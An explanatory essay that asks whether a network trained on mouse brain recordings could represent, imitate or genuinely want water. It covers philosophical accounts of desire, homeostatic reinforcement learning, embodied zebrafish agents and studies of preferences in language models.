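Suppose researchers solved the recording problems, tracked thirst neurons, neuromodulators and blood in many mice for months, and trained a network that forecast a thirsty mouse's brain activity almost perfectly. They might then make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the network represents thirst, that it behaves as if it were thirsty, or that it wants water.

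The network represents thirst if some quantity inside it rises and falls with the mouse's need for water and the network's forecasts depend on that quantity. Researchers could check this dependence by changing the quantity and seeing whether the forecasts change. Decoding thirst from the network would not be enough, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its forecasts. A network could also represent the mouse's thirst without wanting water itself.

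To behave as if it were thirsty, the network needs a real or simulated body that turns its outputs into licks. This behaviour doesn't require representing thirst. A program with one instruction, to lick after the Go odour for 226 trials and then stop, would match the average mouse in Allen and colleagues' experiment.

Whether the network itself wants water depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that.

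### Wanting as a disposition to act

Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three main accounts of what a desire essentially is: something that leads to action, something whose satisfaction brings pleasure, or something that opens a creature to learning from reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the first is the most widely held. Its simplest version, that an organism wants whatever it is disposed to bring about, is too broad, since a person with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Many philosophers prefer a stricter version, in which an organism wants something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring that thing about. For example, a mouse that wants water will lick a spout, and will also press a lever once it learns that the lever delivers water.

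On this account, a network that only writes forecasts to a disk seems to want nothing, because it takes no actions. However, a disposition can exist without showing itself. A sleeping person, for example, can still want a mango. A defender of the network could compare it to a paralysed person and argue that connecting it to a body would reveal a want that was already there. But an engineer has to decide what the network's outputs do, and the number that forecasts a burst in a tongue-moving neuron could just as easily be used to switch on a lamp. A paralysed person's brain developed with a particular body, and its signals have functions in that body.

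Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, whether or not it succeeds. Evolution gave thirst the function of getting animals to drink. A network's stand-in for thirst has a different function, because training keeps whatever reduces the error in the network's forecasts. An engineer who connected the network to a body and kept only the versions that found water might give that state a new function.

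Many human wants would also be hard to find in a recording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent desires, which are affecting someone's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. A man may want new skates for three months but think about them only now and then. An hour of recording could easily contain no activity related to skates, although he would still choose them if he passed a shop. The want presumably persists in the connections between his neurons, and a model trained on the recording can learn about those connections only through the activity they cause.

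### Wanting as pleasure or as learning

On the pleasure account, an organism wants water if it is disposed to enjoy getting it and to dislike going without. Galen Strawson, who defends this view, argues that a creature unable to act could still have desires if it had these feelings. On this account, the network would need feelings to want water, and neither accurate forecasts nor skilful drinking would show that it had them. Berridge's work on rats suggests that wanting and liking can occur separately, which counts against the account, at least for wanting in his sense.

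Timothy Schroeder defended the learning account in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, developing an idea of the philosopher Fred Dretske. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire, and that its essential role is to drive learning. On his theory, to want water is to use representations of water to drive reward-based learning.

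A network with frozen weights apparently fails this condition, however well it copies a thirsty mouse. Its training doesn't help, because the loss measures errors in predicting neural activity, and a drop of water counts the same as any other event. There is one possible exception. In 2018 Jane Wang and her colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many related reward tasks and then froze its weights. It could still learn new tasks, because its activity kept a record of recent choices and rewards. A network trained on recordings of mice that were still learning might acquire a similar ability, although the mice in the International Brain Laboratory map, for example, had already learned their task.

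Critics find Schroeder's theory hard to accept because it allows a creature to want sunny days without being able to move or feel. The theory also has the equally awkward implication that a person who lost all ability to learn from reward would no longer want anything. If she still reached for a glass whenever she was thirsty, most people would say she wanted the water.

### Dennett's Martians

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its parts, or assume that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably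 and in great detail.

The strategy also "works" on a lectern, which could be described as wanting to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description doesn't help predict what it does. The same objection applies to a network that licks after one smell and not after another. The rule "it licks after the first smell" predicts everything the network does, so there is no need to say it wants anything. Attributing wants to a network becomes useful only when its behaviour is more varied.

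Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every movement a person makes by calculating the paths of particles. A woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians predict the same thing, but only after calculating each turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett thinks they have missed a real pattern, because many different movements would have led to the same result.

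Like the Martians, a network that forecasts spikes might predict every lick in a session without capturing the pattern that lets a person predict what the mouse will do when the spout is blocked. The pattern would still exist in the mouse, and the network could learn some of it if its training data contained enough different ways of getting water.

*Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a summary of Dennett's later book, applies the criterion to any system "whatever its innards", so a network would not need a hypothalamus to meet it. The criterion is still demanding in practice. Dennett points out that engineers could attach a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train instead of a boiler, so its states are hardly about heat. If they gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it would be too specialised to do much except heat rooms. A network that received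 taste, smell and blood chemistry, and controlled a tongue and four legs, would be similarly hard to use for anything else. The case for saying that one of its states was about water would therefore be much stronger than for a network that received only spike counts.

### The simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle (1980) rejects this whole approach in *Minds, brains, and programs*, arguing that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He says we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us.

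Searle also responds to the claim that simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would produce an understanding of Chinese. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the sequence of firings, but he thinks nothing there understands Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but leaves out the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in neurons produces mental states. A model trained on neural recordings copies less than the pipes do, because it has no counterpart for each synapse.

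Functionalists believe that mental states are defined by what causes them, what they cause and how they interact. They reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated game of chess is a game of chess, and a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them, even though a simulated storm is not wet. If wanting consists in this kind of causal organisation, a faithful simulation of a mind that wants things would also want things.

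Thirst partly resembles both the storm and the chess game. A simulated mouse is never short of actual water, but an animal can want water without being short of it. In Leib and colleagues' experiments, well-hydrated mice pressed a lever for water when light activated their thirst neurons. So the absence of a real shortage doesn't settle the dispute in Searle's favour. Searle also accepts that a machine made of other materials could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he does not explain how anyone would recognise those powers.

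The functionalist reply is weaker for a recording-trained model than for a structural emulation, because it requires the simulation's internal states to affect one another as the brain's do. A model can match recorded activity through a different mechanism, as Qian and colleagues showed with their line attractors. Such a model would faithfully simulate the activity but not the mind.

### Running a predictor on its own output

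Researchers usually test these networks under easier conditions than a simulated animal would face. The network makes each prediction from real activity up to that moment, so its earlier errors don't carry forward. In free running, a program samples spike counts from the network's forecast, adds them to the history and runs the network again. The network then has to maintain its thirsty state on its own, and its errors become part of its input.

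Small errors can grow very quickly. For example, activity along one direction might shrink by 1 per cent every 50 milliseconds in the brain but grow by 1 per cent in the trained network.

| Time since the start | Real activity | Network running on its own output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1 second | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 10 seconds | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 1 minute | 0.000006 | about 153,000 |

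The error after one step is about 2 per cent, which would be almost undetectable in noisy spike counts, but after a minute the simulated brain is useless.

In *SpikeProphecy*, Minnick, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how well current networks do the easier task, predicting neural activity. Their benchmark uses 105 sessions with about 89,800 neurons, all from mice doing visual tasks. A network receives the last half-second of spike counts and predicts the counts in the next 50 milliseconds. It gets no information about the picture on the screen or the mouse's movements, so some of its errors are unavoidable.

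The researchers trained seven types of network on 39 of the sessions. The table shows how closely the best network's forecasts correlated with the real activity, compared with a baseline that always predicts each neuron's average count.

| What the score measures | Best network | Each neuron's average |
|---|---|---|
| When the population as a whole is more or less active | 0.76 | 0 |
| Which neurons are active at a given moment | 0.55 | 0.07 |
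| Each neuron's own ups and downs, counting variable neurons more heavily | 0.50 | 0 |

Training on all 105 sessions raised the last score to 0.56. Without the extra weight for variable neurons, the average correlation was much lower, ranging from 0.08 to 0.18 across eight groups of regions. The hypothalamus has no group of its own.

Neurons that fire at regular intervals were the hardest to predict, with an average correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.15 for neurons that fire irregularly. Minnick and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the scoring method, which penalises small timing errors heavily when a neuron's spike count hardly varies. They also suggest that these neurons follow an internal rhythm that can't be inferred from the population's recent activity. This could matter for drives, because many serotonin neurons fire slowly and regularly.

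A simpler model that predicted each neuron from its own past also did badly. In one typical session it had a correlation of 0.17 on the data it was fitted to, but across sessions it scored close to zero on later data. The researchers conclude that firing patterns change within a two-hour recording, but they do not test whether thirst contributes to the change.

The benchmark tests predictions only one step ahead of recorded data, so it doesn't show what any of the networks would do after running on its own predictions for a minute. A correlation of 0.5 is impressive for such noisy data, but it doesn't show that a thirst state would persist in a network until it drank.

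When the network is connected to a body, its forecast that the mouse is about to lick becomes an instruction to lick, and the lick affects what the network senses next. But the network learned to predict what mice do, including their mistakes. If the mice in the training data often missed the spout, an accurate network would miss it equally often. A thirsty mouse that misses can adjust its aim, but training didn't penalize the network for predicting a miss when the real mouse missed.

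### Tests for wanting

Experimenters could test such a network much as they test animals, as long as it can run on its own output, control a body and sense the results.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Induced thirst | Makes a sated network thirsty and offers water | An internal state causes the network to seek water |
| Devalued goal | Makes the water unpleasant, then watches whether the network still works for it | The network acts because of what it expects to get |
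| Unfamiliar means | Blocks the usual route to water and offers a new one | The network is pursuing water, not repeating a movement |
| Changed outcomes | Swaps which smell brings water | What the network gets changes what it does later |

To induce thirst, an experimenter could push the network's activity along the State direction that Allen and colleagues found. If the network responded by licking, that would satisfy the simple action-based account but be weak evidence on its own, because the network learned from data in which thirsty activity and licking went together. The experimenter should also push the activity equally far in other directions, to check whether any large disturbance causes licking.

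The devaluation test comes from a 1981 study in which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less. Adams and Dickinson gave no pellets during this test, because otherwise the rats might have stopped simply because they disliked the taste. Adams later found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing out of habit. A network that failed this test might have a similar habit, or it might have no way to represent a bad taste if its training recordings never included one.

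An unfamiliar route to water is the best test of the stricter action-based account, which requires an organism to use whatever means it believes will work. The network would first have to observe, while sated, that a lever produces water, so that it had the information but no reason to use it. If it pressed the lever after the experimenter made it thirsty, Dennett's strategy would predict its behaviour better than a list of its past responses would. Berridge's salt-deprived rats passed a harder version of this test, because they were in a bodily state they had never experienced and approached a lever they had always avoided.

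The last test addresses Schroeder's account. After the swap, a thirsty mouse gradually stops licking after the old smell and starts licking after the new one. A frozen network that receives only half a second of history could not do this, because it would have no information about one trial by the time the next began. If a network did change its behaviour, the experimenter should repeat the test with the network sated. It should then learn much less from water, since the value of a drop depends on thirst.

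The training data would have to exclude recordings of mice taking these tests, or the network could pass by imitation. Even a network that passed all four might feel nothing, so the pleasure account would remain untested.

### What language models add

Language models are predictors that people already run on their own output and connect to actions. A language model learns to predict the next word in human text, then writes by adding its own words to the text one at a time. Some models can also use tools such as web search. Language models have no hypothalamus or body, yet researchers have found that they make consistent choices.

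*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models had fewer cycles, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a single value, predicted their choices more accurately.

Stated preferences can be meaningless, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models could do a short or a long version of the same task, and they chose the short one more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. The models also almost always preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, over real questions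 from Quora.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with where they went in a virtual building. Each room contained one of four types of message: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In some sessions the room with the favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room only 2. The models' statements and behaviour generally agreed, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

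Part of this consistency is fragile. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster gave models pairs of investments in both orders. The models always chose an option that was plainly better, but as the options became closer in value, more choices depended on which came first. Wang and colleagues also cite an attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to get better work out of models by using their preferences as incentives, which had no reliable effect. Similarly, researchers would doubt that a mouse was thirsty if it worked no harder for water than for no reward.

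These studies show that a system can learn to choose consistently without innate drives. Something similar could happen in a model trained on neural recordings, particularly if the recordings came from people pursuing many different goals. However, after language models have learned from text, companies usually train them further, partly by rewarding good answers. A network that only predicts neurons never gets this later training. Wang and colleagues could not compare their models with versions trained only on text, so they cannot tell which stage produced the preferences.

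The preferences also count as desires only on some accounts. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. Tagliabue and Dung accept that their results are not strong evidence of preferences in a more demanding sense. None of this work tested for anything like a drive, which grows when an animal goes without something and fades when it gets enough. Wang and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a model that had spent hours sorting words became more eager to write metaphors.

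## Adding specified drives to a learned model

Modellers who don't expect needs to emerge from training on recordings can add them explicitly. They can build a hybrid model by coupling a network fitted to brain activity to one or more drive modules, which supply needs or reward signals. Nobody seems to have published a hybrid that uses a large network trained on recordings, but researchers have built simulated animals with needs, a virtual fish with a goal of its own, and circuit models that include neuromodulators.

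### Where a drive module can connect

A hybrid model of the thirsty mouse would need a learned network, a readout that turns the network's activity into licks, and a simulated body that tracks its water. The drive module would use the body's state to calculate a level of thirst, d, which could affect the network in several places.

| Connection | What the module does | Effect of switching it off |
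|---|---|---|
| Input | Raises or lowers each neuron's activity in proportion to d | Activity returns to the sated pattern |
| Gain | Multiplies responses to water, or to cues for water, by d | The cues stop prompting licks at once |
| Action bias | Makes licking more likely as d rises | Licking drops, but activity elsewhere hardly changes |
| Reward signal | Adjusts the network's weights after each drop | Learned habits remain |

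The action bias is the easiest to build but the least useful for modelling a brain, because the simulated mouse would lick while its neural activity still resembled that of a sated mouse. Adding thirst as an input to the neurons is more realistic. Allen and colleagues' recordings show which neurons fire more and which fire less in a thirsty mouse, so a modeller could estimate how strong the input to each neuron should be.

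*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model of the basal ganglia with a similar gain, in which the body's state modulates values that the animal has already learned. Berridge's salt-deprived rats show why this matters, because they changed how they behaved towards the lever before any new reward could have retrained them.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning normally takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate it from the body. They describe the body's state as a list of quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose, temperature and blood osmolality. Each has a set point, h*. The drive is a measure of the total distance from the set points:

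D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, so that large shortages count for disproportionately more. If an outcome changes the body by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For example, suppose n is 4, m is 2, and a mouse is 3 units short of water and 2 units short of food. Each drop of water or mouthful of food supplies one unit, and at every step the mouse takes whichever gives the larger immediate reward.

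| Step | Thirst | Hunger | Drive | Reward for water | Reward for food | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 | Water |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 1.53 | 1.53 | Tie, takes water |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.12 | 0.12 | 2.71 | Food |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Tie, takes water |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.41 | 1.00 | Food |

A drop of water is worth 4.19 at the first step, but its value is negative at the last, when the mouse is no longer thirsty. Hunger also lowers the value of water. If the mouse had not been hungry at the start, the first drop would have been worth 5. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way, such as hunger reducing sexual behaviour.

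The formula also makes the agent avoid risk, because a double portion is worth less than twice as much as a single one. At a thirst of 3 with no hunger, one drop is worth 5 and two drops at once are worth 8. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated a choice between a steady supply of energy and an erratic one with the same average, the agent learned to prefer the steady one.

Real mice do not follow the table closely. Richman and colleagues' hungry and thirsty mice chose food or water many times in a row, whereas this simulated mouse switches as soon as the other need becomes greater. A penalty for switching might produce longer runs of the same choice, but the modeller would have to add it.

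### Why reward and stability come to the same thing

The main theorem in Keramati and Gutkin's paper is that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. The reason is visible when the rewards are added up. With a discount factor γ below 1,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive after each step

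The agent can't change its starting drive, so it can earn more only by lowering its later drive, and by doing so early. If γ is 1, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one. In the example, eating both mouthfuls before drinking earns 9.85, the same as the order in the table, although the mouse stays very thirsty for longer. If γ is 0.9, the order in the table earns 8.7 and eating first earns 7.7.

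Since the agent works for future rewards, it can also act before a need exists. Keramati and Gutkin use an experiment in which animals were given a distinctive cue and then alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduces the later deviation from normal temperature. A drive that acts purely as a gain can't explain this, since the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue appears and there is no existing need for the gain to multiply.

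*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the work that followed, including deep-learning versions that control simulated bodies from camera images and one that ran on a real robot. In another version, by Dulberg and colleagues, each need has its own sub-agent and the sub-agents compete to choose the action, which made learning more efficient in complex environments. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) arrives at Keramati and Gutkin's reward signal while solving a more general mathematical problem, so the formula is less arbitrary than it may look.

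### Estimating what a drop will do

The body takes many minutes to absorb water, but dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected drop at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore calculate the reward from an estimate of the drop's effect, based on its taste and feel in the mouth, while the body's state changes by the actual effect:

r = D(H) − D(H + estimated K)

This explains an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Water that the animal cannot taste has an estimated effect of zero, so it produces no reward even though it reduces thirst. Saccharin is rewarding even though it supplies no calories, because its taste leads to an estimate that calories will arrive.

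The estimate also makes the agent vulnerable, because the theorem holds only if the estimate is right on average. To reproduce overeating, Keramati and Gutkin had to add a term, T, that rewards eating very tasty food whatever the state of the body. Their simulated agent then settled above its set point. This matches observed overeating, but the modellers chose T rather than deriving it from the body's needs. A designer who keeps adding terms can make a hand-written drive fit almost any behaviour.

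Researchers have compared hand-written drives with neural recordings. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a reward based on such a drive to explain how dopamine responses to sodium change with both the animal's need and the taste. This indirectly supports connecting drives to reward in a hybrid model, although the researchers chose the form of the drive in advance.

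### A virtual fish with a goal of its own

Some animal behaviour serves no bodily need. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) specifies a drive for exploration and compares the resulting network with recordings from nearly the whole brain of larval zebrafish. The method is called 3M-Progress, short for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress.

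The recordings come from a 2019 study by Yu Mu and colleagues, who held fish by the head above moving stripes that simulated a backward current. When the stripes stopped responding to the fish's tail movements, the fish swam hard for a while, gave up, and later tried again. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled the failed attempts. Astrocytes, which are glial cells and do not spike, accumulated this signal as calcium. Once the calcium was high enough, it led other neurons to suppress swimming.

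Keller and colleagues' fish is a chain of six segments with motors at its five joints. It receives 64-by-64-pixel images, along with the positions and speeds of its joints. Recurrent networks turn these inputs into movements. A separate network, the world model, predicts the next sensory input from the current one and the fish's action.

The agent first learns to swim in ordinary simulated water, and the researchers then freeze its world model as a memory of how water normally behaves. They put the agent in the experimental setup, where swimming has no effect, and train a second world model there. The mismatch, ε, is the difference between the two models' predictions. The reward is the distance between the current mismatch and its recent average:

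r = |average ε − ε|

Suppose futile swimming produces a mismatch of 1 and resting a mismatch of 0, and each new value makes up a tenth of the running average. After a long bout of swimming, the average is 1 and the reward has fallen to zero. If the fish stops, its reward is 0.90 at the next step, then 0.81, then 0.73. By the eighth step, resting would give a reward of 0.43 and swimming 0.47, so a fish that took the larger reward would start swimming again. A small penalty for effort, which this example leaves out, encourages the agent to try resting during training.

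The researchers trained other agents with the same body on rival goals.

| Goal | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Curiosity (ICM) | Events that the world model predicts badly |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar sensory input |
| Disagreement | Events on which three world models differ |
| Learning progress (γ-Progress) | Events that the world model is currently learning to predict |
| Maximum entropy | Varied actions |
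| Energy saving | Using little force |
| 3M-Progress | A change in mismatch with the frozen memory |

By 10 million simulation steps, the 3M-Progress agent was switching between swimming and resting, while the standard exploration methods settled into constant activity or constant passivity. The energy-saving agent, which Keller and colleagues call homeostatic, has no internal quantity to keep near a set point. Its failure is therefore not evidence against Keramati and Gutkin.

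The researchers matched each recorded cell to the single artificial unit whose activity correlated best with it, without fitting combinations of units. Recordings from different fish agreed almost perfectly by this measure, which set the ceiling for the models close to 100 per cent. The 3M-Progress agent captured nearly all of the explainable variation in both neurons and astrocytes, and it was the only model that performed best on both brain activity and behaviour. The comparison also included a randomly initialized network, the average response of another fish's brain and a hand-written controller that stops swimming once futility passes a threshold.

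The score is less impressive than it sounds because, as Hadi (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a report on a talk by Keller, two patterns account for nearly all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this task. A network that contains one burst-like signal and one slow ramp can therefore match most of the cells. A model driven by curiosity explained about 60 per cent of the neural variance but produced the wrong behaviour. A model trained on recordings and judged only on prediction would have the same weakness, since it could get a respectable score with the wrong drive or none.

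The conference version, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, describes the agent as the first with a body to predict brain data "without any behavioral or neural training data". This is accurate, but the researchers still shaped the agent's frozen memory. To create it, they rewarded an earlier agent for swimming to a target and gave it enough time to rest there, so that the memory covered both swimming and resting. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Keller, a doctoral student there, as saying that these fixed memories add "just enough flexibility" to capture real exploration. The design does not include hunger, so the virtual fish would behave the same whether it was starved or well fed.

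No part of 3M-Progress is trained on recordings, so it is an alternative to a hybrid model. Its results suggest that a modeller could give a network a drive and a body, let it learn with them, and use recordings only to check the outcome. This avoids adding a drive to a cortex model that is already trained, but modelling a human this way would require simulating something like a childhood.

### Circuit models with modulators built in

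Neuroscience News' *AI Brain Model Shows How Neurons Learn, and Where They Fail* describes a model that Anand Pathak, Richard Granger, Earl Miller and others built from known rules about how neurons connect, without training it on animal data. The model combines a cortex, a striatum, a brainstem and a group of neurons that release acetylcholine. It learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories about as quickly and as erratically as laboratory animals did.

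Early in this model's training, bursts of acetylcholine add noise to the striatum, so the model tries varied responses. As learning proceeds, the cortex and striatum strengthen connections that suppress the neurons that release acetylcholine, and the choices become consistent. The activity of about 20 per cent of the model's neurons predicted errors, and the team then found the same kind of cell in monkey recordings it already had. That finding supports the model, though the account comes from an institute's press office and several of the researchers have founded a company to sell such models.

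*Cholinergic midbrain afferents modulate striatal circuits and shape encoding of action strategies* reports that the real striatum also receives acetylcholine from two midbrain nuclei, and that blocking this supply impaired habit formation. More importantly for motivation, noise that encourages exploration is different from a need such as thirst, which normally makes the juice or water in these experiments worth earning for a monkey. The press account mentions nothing in the model that corresponds to thirst.

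A model with a brainstem component doesn't necessarily have drives either. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a whole-brain model constrained by an atlas of cell numbers, cell types and projections. It links a sensory layer and a network in the thalamus to a brainstem integrator, which adds up recent experiences to guide a decision. The integrator creates a lasting internal state, but that state tracks events in the outside world rather than a shortage in the body.

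In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026) proposes combining this anatomical approach with machine learning. Modellers would build the wiring between brain areas and the different cell types into a recurrent network, then train it on many cognitive tasks. Each model area would correspond to a known brain area from the start, so modellers would not have to look for the best match after training. In one of his examples, a network with several types of inhibitory cell learned to switch between sorting cards by colour and by shape. Its performance fell to chance when the researchers silenced the type that targets dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive input.

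Wang puts the prefrontal cortex at the core of the proposed model and describes no hypothalamus or drive component. One of the networks he discusses learned to choose between offers by multiplying the amount of a reward, A, by its probability, p. Two units of juice at a probability of 0.5 are worth 1 to this network, however much juice it has already had. A drive module could enter the formula as a gain:

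value = d × A × p

Here d would fall from 1 towards 0 as the simulated monkey drank. Anatomical maps of which areas receive fibres from the hypothalamus would help a modeller decide where to put that multiplication. These fibres are easier to place in a model like Wang's than in a network whose units have no fixed location.

### Nothing in the code is marked as food

Keramati and Gutkin's formula requires, as an input, the effect an outcome will have on the body. In their simulations, the programmer supplies this number. A hybrid model would have to get it from the learned network, which represents a piece of cheese as a pattern of activity across thousands of units. Nothing labels that pattern as food or specifies which need the cheese would meet. Training the network on another animal's recordings, or from a different random start, would probably produce a different pattern for the same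 cheese.

Animals are born with part of the solution, since dedicated nerves carry taste and gut signals to the brainstem. This is one reason some neuroscientists assign innate drives to a steering subsystem with its own sensors. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the estimate of an outcome's effect to earlier learning or evolution. A cue such as the sight of cheese can then acquire value because the taste follows it.

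A modeller could copy this arrangement by giving the drive module its own simulated tongue and gut and letting its reward signal train the network. The network would then need weights that can still change, and enough simulated meals to learn from. Alternatively, the modeller could fit a decoder to recordings labelled with what the animal ate, and connect its output to the module. This is quicker, but the decoder may respond to something that accompanies food instead of the food itself. In the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, for example, reward and licking are almost inseparable, so a decoder fitted to them might detect licking. The module would then reward the simulated mouse for licking an empty spout.

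A modeller could add a curiosity drive to a network trained on recordings without knowing what its units represent, provided the network could act and observe the results. In 3M-Progress, for example, the reward depends on how the current mismatch between two predictions compares with its recent average, and both predictions are already inside the model. Hunger, fear of snakes and fondness for a friend are harder to add, because they depend on whether the thing encountered is food, a snake or a friend.

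A friend is harder to identify than food. Friendship has no sensory signal equivalent to taste, and the same face can belong to a friend one year and a rival the next. The module would need access to what the cortex has learned about a particular person and the history between them, and a way to interpret how the cortex encodes that information.

### A cortex that already contains its drives' effects

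Adding a drive module to a trained network is also difficult because the recorded cortex belonged to an animal with drives, and training may have absorbed their effects into the network's own connections. In the earlier example of a hidden thirst signal, the cortex kept half of its activity from one step to the next, but the fitted model learned to keep 90%.

Suppose a modeller now adds the correct thirst input, which contributes 0.4 at every step. The real cortex settles at an activity of

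0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

and the hybrid model settles at

0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0

The thirst module is correct and the network predicted its training data perfectly, but together they produce five times too much activity because both include the effect of thirst. To avoid this double counting, the modeller would have to refit the network with thirst as an explicit input, using recordings in which thirst varied independently of cortical activity.

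The cortex's history also has advantages. A mouse that has spent its life looking for food and water has probably learned to distinguish the things that matter for eating and drinking, so useful codes should exist even if nobody has labelled them. This only helps if the added drives match the mouse's own. If a modeller gave a network trained on mouse recordings a human wish for approval, the network would have no representation of approval for the drive module to reward.

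### Drives without an agreed formula

Physiologists can measure the set point for thirst, but nobody knows what quantity a drive for company would regulate, and people differ in how much company they want. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that homeostatic learning might extend to social life. They cite work by Liu, Rahman and colleagues on hypothalamic pathways that regulate social interaction, and a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people treat financial goals as set points.

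In Keramati and Gutkin's equation, consuming more is punishing once an animal has reached its set point. This is reasonable for water, but most people who exceed a savings target aren't unhappy to receive more money. The target might move upwards as they approach it, but the modeller would then need a rule for how it moves, which the theory doesn't supply.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) takes up one ingredient of concern for others. In one condition, each simulated agent receives information about its partner's internal state as well as its own. A simple way to turn such information into a motive would be

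total drive = own drive + c × partner's drive

If c is 0.5, relieving a partner's hunger is worth half as much as relieving one's own. But c would have to differ between a child, a stranger and an enemy, for whom it might be negative. It would also have to change after a betrayal. In the simulation, the agent is given the partner's state as a number, whereas people have to infer hunger or sadness from faces and words, which raises the problem of unlabelled codes again.

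Other human motives, such as pride, revenge or the wish to be fair, do not have even this much of a formula. If two laboratories added human social drives to the same cortical model, they would probably produce people with noticeably different characters, and cortical recordings would not show which was right.

### Writing the drive or fitting it

A modeller could fit a drive to recordings from the hypothalamus instead of inventing one. Both approaches have drawbacks that vary by drive.

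| | Hand-written drive | Drive fitted to hypothalamic recordings |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A known quantity, a set point and a few constants | Many neurons followed across different levels of need |
| Main strength | Gives an answer in states that nobody has recorded | Can capture delays and interactions that nobody anticipated |
| Main weakness | Omits whatever its designer did not think of | May mistake an unrecorded input for the drive itself |
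| How to make the model thirsty | Change the water level | Find out which fitted variable corresponds to thirst |

In Cao and colleagues' mice, hunger's effect on aggression towards pups depended on how long the hunger neurons' fibres had been active and on the stage of the oestrous cycle. A simple formula would miss this, and few designers would have written such a rule in advance. The fitted models of aggression and mating in the hypothalamus are the closest existing examples of fitted drive modules, but they do not send signals to a model of the cortex.

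For thirst, a more attractive option is a compromise in which the modeller keeps the hand-written equation and uses recordings to fit its constants or reject it. Keramati and Gutkin propose a test of this kind. Many earlier models multiply the size of an outcome by the level of need, so a bigger portion always has a higher value. With a thirst of 3, no hunger and the constants used above, that rule and the hand-written equation give very different values for a single large portion.

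| Drops delivered at once | Reward as a fall in drive | Need multiplied by amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | −7 | 42 |

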